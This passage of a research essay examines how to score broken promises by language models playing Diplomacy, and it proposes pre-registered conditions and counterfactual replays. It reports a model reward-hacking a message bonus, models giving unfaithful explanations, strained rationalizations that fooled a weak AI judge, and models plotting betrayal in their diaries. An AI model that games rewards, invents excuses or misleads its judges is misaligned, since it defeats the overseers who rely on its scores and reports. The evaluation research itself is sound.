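The explanations were accurate about cost but often left out how the evidence was presented, even though this changed many choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always mentioned probability, which changed few. Tafveez picked cases where a change might alter the decision, so the figures don't measure how often explanations are inaccurate in general. They do show that a model can cite a relevant fact that made little difference to its choice. A model playing France could write at length about the German army in Burgundy when an instruction to expand aggressively had caused its decision.

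Models often give no reason for breaking their word. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements in their one-round games and rate how aware the model seemed of breaking its word. For most models, most of the ratings were low. The lowest rating meant that the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, and the next lowest meant that it mentioned the announcement without acknowledging the change. A judge who supplied a condition in such a case would be crediting the model with a consideration it showed no sign of having. The low ratings are also a reason not to assume that every break is a deliberate deception.

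Human players do invent excuses, and some admit it at the time. *Should I Trust You?* sorted the 842 messages that players in Peskov and colleagues' games had marked as lies, using a keyword search that put 27 of them in a class called false excuses. In one, a player apologized for an order they said they had forgotten to change. The search looked only for "sorry" and "busy", and it had already assigned messages with words such as "move" or "support" to another class, so the count is very rough and can't show how often players make false excuses. But a judge who took apologies at face value would sometimes be wrong.

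### What a lenient score would teach

Training a model on a score that allows excuses rewards the model for making them. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how readily a model in Diplomacy exploits a loose score. They trained the open model Qwen3-235B on its results in the game, giving it one point for each supply center gained. To encourage negotiation, they also gave it 0.02 points for each message sent during a movement phase. The model learned to send duplicate messages. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which were not rewarded.

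Fifty messages were worth only one supply center, and the model still learned to exploit this. An excuse could be worth much more. Suppose training deducts half a point for each promise that the judge counts as broken. A model that attaches a reason to every promise, as Birsan advises, might avoid many of those deductions by adding a few words. It wouldn't need to plan any deception, because training would favor promises with convenient reasons for scoring better. A developer who used the score only to choose between finished models would have the same problem on a smaller scale, since they could end up choosing the model that made the best excuses.

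In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that excuses can appear even when nobody rewards them. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to prefer certain answers, such as an immediate payoff over a larger one later, and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and wrote increasingly strained arguments that it was following them.

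Howe and Carroll also tested whether these arguments misled a judge. An untrained copy of Llama 3 8B correctly flagged some answers as violations when given only the answer, but approved them when also given the model's reasoning. The number of such cases rose with training in all five tasks. A more capable judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled in at most two of about 60 cases. This is a good reason to use a strong judge, though a developer scoring millions of messages during training will be tempted to use a cheap one. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, and their tasks had checkable answers, unlike a dispute over what two players took for granted.

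A model would also learn bad habits under strict scoring. It can avoid breaking promises by never making one that anyone can check. Birsan suggests that Germany replace "I will not bounce you in Sweden" with "England thinks I will not bounce you in Sweden". Russia may hear the same assurance, but Germany has promised nothing. White prefers to withhold information. In his example, Russia asks what Germany intends, and Austria says that it discussed only non-aggression with Germany, though it knows about a German plan to keep Russia out of Sweden. Neither message would count as a promise under strict scoring. A model might also learn to keep a promise when everyone would agree that it no longer applied, but that does less damage than a habit of lying with an excuse ready.

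### Which mistake costs more

A judge can count a break when the promise really had a condition that failed, or can excuse a break when the promise had no such condition. Let $p$ be the probability that both players understood the condition, $K$ the cost of wrongly counting a break, and $L$ the cost of wrongly excusing one. Excusing the break is the better bet when

$$pK > (1-p)L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{K+L}.$$

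If wrongly excusing a broken promise is as bad as wrongly calling it a betrayal, the judge should excuse it whenever the promise more likely than not had the unstated condition. If wrongly excusing it is nine times as bad, the judge should excuse it only when at least 90% sure of the condition. How lenient the judge should be therefore depends on what the score is for.

| Use | Cost of wrongly counting a break | Cost of wrongly excusing one |
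|---|---|---|
| Describing a game | Calls a fair player a traitor | Hides a stab that shaped the game |
| Ranking models | Punishes models that are attacked more | Rewards models that explain themselves better |
| Training | Teaches rigid or evasive promises | Teaches ready-made excuses |
| Judging safety | Wastes reviewers' time and may unfairly condemn a model | Lets a deceptive model pass |

Someone describing a single game hardly needs to decide whether to infer an unstated condition, because they can report both the broken promise and the likely reason for it. Excusing the player does little harm in such a description, as long as it mentions the broken promise.

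For a ranking, it matters most whether scoring mistakes affect all the models equally. If a judge wrongly excused the same share of every model's broken promises, the rates would be too low but the order would stay the same. The order can change if some models are attacked more often or write more persuasively than others. Strict scoring is affected only by the difference in attacks, which a researcher can count from the board, while persuasiveness is harder to measure.

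$p$ changes during training. A condition that players share 70% of the time in ordinary games will be genuine much less often once a model learns that mentioning it removes a penalty. A threshold that was reasonable before training may become far too lenient, and the developer might not notice because the score would be improving.

For a safety evaluator, excusing real deception is usually the worst error. But treating every broken promise as deception could produce so many false alarms that the few cases that matter are hard to find. The evaluator can reasonably flag every broken promise for review and accept an excuse only with strong evidence.

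### Reliability and deception as separate questions

One compromise is to use strict scoring to measure reliability and to judge deception separately. If France sends its army to Paris after warning England, the promise counts as broken, but there is no sign of deception. If Germany plans to block Sweden while promising not to, the promise is broken and Germany was deceptive. Neither verdict requires anyone to invent a condition. France's excuse about Paris can still reduce its blame if it passes the tests for a third player's stab, but the promise still counts as broken.

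This works well for most of the disputed cases, but not quite for Turkey, which fights back after Russia attacks. Russia wasn't relying on Turkey to stay passive under attack, so counting the counterattack as unreliable wouldn't help Turkey's future allies. Nor would it help to count France as unreliable for withholding support after England told it to forget the promise. Even a reliability score has to make exceptions when the promisee attacks or releases the promiser, though a program can identify attacks from the orders and releases from the promisee's messages.

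A single betrayal rate is also a crude measure of reliability. The two models with identical habits scored 13% and 22%, but an ally would find it more useful to know that each keeps 90% of its promises in peace and 60% under attack.

Measuring deception is the harder part. *Should I Trust You?* gave a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the board, the recent messages and the orders that CICERO would expect from the sender, and asked it whether the sender was being truthful. The model called 45.5% of the messages deceptive, but fewer than one in ten of those were lies according to the players who had sent them. The paper's own detector, which estimates who would gain from a proposal, caught only about a quarter of the 80 lies in the test but wrongly flagged just one true message. Llama 3.1 8B is small and old, and a current model would probably do better, but these results are a reason to test a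 judge of deception before trusting it.

The further judgment also can't be limited to broken promises. Only 286 of the 842 messages that players marked as lies contained words about moves, so a check that starts with broken promises about moves would miss most of the lies. It would also miss a player who promised an order without intending to give it, then gave it anyway.

Even with separate scores, people may read a high betrayal rate as a charge of deception, whatever the researchers intended, so the figure from strict scoring would be better described as a rate of unkept promises. This isn't a reason to infer unstated conditions, though, because a low rate would be just as misleading if the judge had reached it by accepting excuses that nobody could see in the published number.

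## Scoring rules that separate excuses from pretexts

A researcher who infers unstated conditions can at least choose them before anyone knows whether the promise was kept. Then neither the promisor nor the judge can excuse a broken promise by searching for a condition that happened to fail. Nobody appears to have used this procedure on Diplomacy promises, though researchers have tried parts of it elsewhere.

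| What the researcher does | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|
| Has an annotator list a promise's unstated conditions without seeing later orders | Proposed; researchers have hidden facts from judges in other tasks |
| Leaves a promise out of the count only if a listed condition failed | Proposed |
| Records notice separately | Proposed for Diplomacy; tried in a simulated office chat |
| Publishes the strict and condition-inferring rates together | Proposed; Shi and colleagues pair two similar rates |
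| Replays a position with and without the stab | Proposed; researchers have replayed Diplomacy positions for other purposes |

### Listing conditions before the outcome

The annotator, a person or a language model, gets the board at the time of the promise and the messages that promisor and promisee had exchanged by then. The annotator doesn't see messages to other players, because a condition the promisee couldn't have known about doesn't limit what the promisor owed. For each candidate condition, the annotator asks whether both players would have said "of course" if a bystander had suggested it. Judges often disagree about such things, so it would be safer to have two annotators work separately and keep only the conditions they both list.

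A program must be able to check each condition against the later board or messages. "The army in Picardy still exists" qualifies, but "France is reasonably safe" does not.

For France's promise in the spring of 1902, a sensible list of conditions might include that the English fleet is still in the North Sea, the army in Picardy still exists, and England has not attacked France. All of these hold in the fall, so the promise is due, and France breaks it by sending the army to Paris. The threat to Paris may still excuse France, and the researcher can note that beside the broken promise. An annotator could also have listed "no enemy unit is next to a French home center", but would have had to do so without knowing whether it would help France.

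Hiding the outcome guards against hindsight bias. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites research showing that people who know an outcome overstate how likely it had seemed. Jhang asked recent language models how likely various everyday outcomes were, then revealed an outcome and told them to set it aside and estimate again. The estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash instead fell on average, as if the models were overcorrecting. A judge that overcorrected might reject honest conditions.

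Withholding a fact seems to work better than asking a model to disregard it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models judged disputes after each received the verdict of a copy of itself that did not know which side was the user's. They accepted that verdict in 85% and 79% of cases, and favored the user much less than they did under simpler remedies. Some bias remained because the models sometimes overruled the blind copy in the user's favor. A judge who later learns about the German army should therefore not be able to revise the annotator's list.

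The annotator shouldn't see France's explanation either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but a false note from a supposed expert still lowered the score it gave from 0.99 to 0.70 and made it fail the agent. That note was hostile to the agent, but a friendly one from France might be just as persuasive.

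### Applying the list

If a listed condition fails, the program leaves the promise out of the count whether the player kept it or not. The lists have to be short, since every added condition removes more promises. A researcher can test whether the conditions matter by comparing how often they failed before kept and broken promises. If they had failed before 30% of the broken promises and 29% of the kept ones, the players evidently paid little attention to them.

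A warning doesn't undo a broken promise, so it belongs in a separate column. That column should show whether the player sent a warning and when it arrived. In the benchmark games of *Democratizing Diplomacy*, each phase had three rounds of messages, and all the models wrote at the same time within a round. If France warned England in the first round, England would have two more rounds to find help, but if the warning came in the last round, England couldn't even reply.

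The researcher then publishes the strict rate and the condition-inferring rate together. If the gap between them is large, the model's good reputation depends on the annotators' list. Shi and colleagues similarly report each rate of broken announcements alongside the premeditation rate, so readers don't have to assume that every break was a planned deception.

### Two models with 200 promises each

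In this invented example, models A and B each have 200 promises due, and other players stab A much more often than B. The annotators were generous and listed "no third player stabs the promisor" as a condition of every promise.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Broken after a third player's stab | 30 of 50 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Broken at other times | 30 of 150 (20%) | 36 of 190 (18.9%) |
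| Strict rate | 30% | 20% |
| Rate leaving out every promise due after a stab | 20% | 18.9% |
| Rate counting every break after a stab as kept | 15% | 18% |

By the strict rate, A breaks promises 1.5 times as often as B. The two look almost equally reliable when promises due after a stab are left out, so most of the difference comes from those promises. Counting breaks after a stab as kept promises would make A look more reliable than B, even though A breaks promises at a higher rate both after stabs and otherwise.

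B's 40% comes from only ten promises. Even if those were independent, B's true rate after a stab could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The figures show that A was in that situation five times as often as B, but this range is too wide to show that A reacts worse to a stab.

It would be too generous to blame the stab for all 30 of A's breaks after one. A breaks 20% of its promises when nobody has stabbed it. If it had broken the 50 promises at the same rate, it would have broken 10 of them anyway, leaving 20 for the stab to explain:

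$$30 - 0.20 \times 50 = 20.$$

The same calculation leaves about two extra breaks for B. Subtracting the extra breaks from the strict count gives 40 broken promises out of 200 for A, or 20%, and about 38 out of 200 for B, or 18.9%. Leaving out every promise due after a stab gives the same rates, because both methods assume that, without the stab, a model would have behaved as it does at other times.

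The 20 is the number of breaks the stab caused minus the number it prevented. A stab can prevent breaks by making a player more faithful, as when France needs England more after losing Germany as an ally. If that happened, A would have broken fewer than 10 of the 30 promises anyway, and the stab caused more than 20 of the breaks.

### Caused by the stab, but still opportunism

Even if the stab caused 20 breaks, A doesn't necessarily have an excuse for them. Germany's attack may have led France to drop its promise because Paris was in danger. Or it may have led France to take Belgium because the attack had drawn German units away from there. In both cases France would have kept its promise if Germany had not attacked, but only the danger to Paris is any kind of excuse.

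To separate these cases, someone has to apply the tests for a third player's stab to each of the 30 breaks. The main questions are whether the order defended against the attack and whether a less harmful order would have worked. Suppose 12 breaks pass and 18 fail. The stab caused at least 20 of the 30, so at least eight of the breaks it caused have no excuse.

CICERO's estimates of how good a position is, which *Should I Trust You?* used to detect deceptive offers, could help separate excuses from pretexts. A researcher could use them to compare the order France gave with the least harmful order that would have protected Paris. Suppose supporting England is worth 0.10 to France, defending Paris 0.14, and seizing Belgium 0.16. France could have avoided most of its loss by defending Paris, so if it seized Belgium, it wanted more than safety. The estimates show what France stood to gain but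 not why it acted, and nobody has used them to judge excuses.

The estimate that 10 breaks would have happened anyway may be too low, because players don't choose their victims at random. They stab neighbors who have left centers open, are growing too fast or have a reputation for breaking promises. Before many of the stabs, A may already have been in trouble or about to betray someone itself. If A would have broken 40% of its promises in those positions without any stab, then 20 of the 30 breaks would have happened anyway, and only 10 were due to the stabs.

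More games wouldn't solve this. They would make the rate for A's calm positions more precise, but those positions would still differ from the ones in which another player stabbed A. The researcher needs to know what A would have done in the same position without the stab.

### Replaying one position many times

*Democratizing Diplomacy* introduced a method, Critical State Analysis, that could answer that question. The researchers choose an important phase of a game and have the models replay it many times under an experimental condition, such as new instructions. Full games are expensive and vary so much that a researcher needs many of them to detect an effect. Replaying one phase 30 to 120 times uses about one eightieth as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as playing the same number of full games. The researchers ran experiments with 120 repetitions for less than $10.

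The researchers used the method for two purposes, neither involving excuses. One was to improve the models' instructions. When the small model Devstral-Small played all seven powers, more orders succeeded if they added a short list of possible moves, explained support with twelve examples, or left out the history of past orders.

The other was the experiment in which Turkey had to win over six hostile powers. The researchers set up the game state themselves and ran 20 trials for each method of persuasion. So they have altered a game state to answer a question, but they haven't removed a stab from one.

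To do that for France, a researcher would go back to the spring of 1902, just after the players had finished negotiating. France has already promised England its support for the fall. In one version, the German army moves from Munich to Burgundy, as it did in the original game, and in the other it stays in Munich. The other spring orders are the same in both versions, and the rules determine their results, so the models only have to replay the fall negotiation and orders.

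Suppose they play the fall 120 times from each version. France withholds its support in 90 runs with the German army in Burgundy (75%) and in 30 runs without it (25%). The stab has then raised the rate by 50 percentage points, give or take about 11. With 30 runs of each version, the margin would be about 22 points. The results also say something about a single break. If France withholds its support after the stab, the chance that it would have given it without the stab is at least

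$$\frac{75 - 25}{75} \approx 67\%.$$

This deals with the problem that stabs don't happen at random, because the researcher decides which version has one, and whatever made France an attractive victim is present in both.

### What could go wrong in a replay

A model may act differently when it plays the same position twice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, measured this in Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies. They saved 30 games at the start of each day. When they replayed days from these saves without changing any messages, 14.2% of the other players' votes and 9.3% of the targets chosen at night differed from the original game.

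A researcher therefore has to compare a replay that leaves out the stab with a replay that keeps it, rather than with the original Diplomacy game. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests explanations of why AI agents failed at a task, uses the same safeguard. It replaces the action that supposedly caused the failure and lets the agent continue, then restarts the agent from the same point with its original action as a placebo.

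Small effects are hard to detect even with this control. The largest effect in the Werewolf study was a change of about four percentage points in votes, and even with 4,335 replays it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They also treated whole games, not single days, as independent. Similarly, 120 replays of one Diplomacy position give a good estimate for that position but little evidence of how model A reacts to stabs in general.

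The researcher also has to keep the two versions consistent. A model in *Democratizing Diplomacy* is given its diary, relationships and past orders as well as the map. If the researcher only moved the German army back to Munich, France's diary might still contain a complaint about the attack. Starting from the spring orders avoids this, as long as France writes new diary entries from then on in each version.

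The prompt also contains only the current round's messages, so in the fall France sees a promise from the spring only if its diary mentions it. The researcher should make sure the promise appears in both versions, because otherwise the experiment may partly measure forgetting.

Changing a single order can still change several things at once. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that restarting from a saved state with one factor altered doesn't prove causation by itself, and that researchers must state their assumptions and possible confounders. The German army in Burgundy threatens Paris, but it can also cut the support from Picardy, so France might withhold that support because it expects the order to fail.

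Another version of the position could separate these reasons. Suppose France has a second army in Marseilles, too far away to defend Paris. The researcher leaves the German army in Burgundy but starts France's second army in Gascony, where it can defend Paris. If France now usually supports England, the danger to Paris was probably its reason for withholding support before. If France withholds support as often as before, defending Paris looks like a pretext, though France may still have thought the support was useless.

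If Austria says it attacked Russia because Turkey had warned of a stab, researchers can test the excuse by deleting Turkey's warning and replaying the decision to see whether Austria still attacks. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) replays decisions with selected messages removed, and counts a predicted reduction as confirmed if the behavior becomes at most half as common and the two 95% intervals don't overlap. A drop in attacks would show that the warning affected Austria's decision but wouldn't identify the reasoning behind it, a limit the paper notes for its own replays.

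All this is affordable with small models. Replaying each of A's 50 promises after a stab 120 times, with and without the stab, would cost less than $1,000 at the 2025 price. Strong models cost much more. *Democratizing Diplomacy* reports that benchmarking a model over 20 full games cost $15 for Mistral-Small and $250 for o3. Human players can't replay a position without remembering what happened last time.

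### What private diaries can add

A replay shows how a model tends to behave in a position, but France's private diary may show what it was planning in the original game. In *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, Duffy (2025) and his colleagues gave the models diaries for setting goals and reflecting on past moves, negotiations and outcomes. The models also rate each other from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally). These features were meant to help the models play, but they also provide dated evidence. One screenshot shows diary entries in which Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 plot to betray each other.

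The most useful entries are those France wrote before the stab. If it wrote in the spring that it would leave England's fleet without help, the German army that arrived later can't have caused that decision. A fall entry in which France blames the German army is much weaker evidence, since models' stated reasons often leave out what influenced them.

The ratings could also help. If France already rated England as an enemy in the spring, its promise was suspect from the start. But researchers should compare a model's ratings only with its own earlier ones. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, GPT-4o rated more than 40% of its relationships lower than the other power did, while Llama 4 Maverick rated about 40% of its relationships higher. Nearly all the models also rated other powers lower as their own side gained supply centers, so a falling rating for England might only mean that France was winning.

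A researcher could also ask France privately, when it makes the promise, what would make it withhold the support. Shi and colleagues came close to this in their experiments with private plans, asking each agent how it would react to the others' announcements. If France answered "a German attack on Paris", that would be good evidence that it hadn't invented the excuse later, though England still wouldn't have agreed to the condition. The question might also suggest an excuse that France would not have thought of. Reminding France in the fall of its answer, as Shi and colleagues reminded agents of their plans, might make it more likely to act on that answer.

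Diaries alone can't show whether an excuse is a pretext. France may have written nothing about England, or recorded a plan it never seriously meant to follow. A developer who based training rewards on diaries would also teach models to write innocent-looking ones.

Replays can test some of the explanations in a diary. Suppose France writes in its fall diary that it withheld support because of the German army, but it withholds support just as often in replays where that army stays in Munich. That explanation is probably wrong, even if France wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Or suppose France plans in its spring diary to abandon England, but nearly always gives the support in replays where Germany doesn't attack. France was insincere when it made the promise, but Germany's attack may still have caused it to withhold support.
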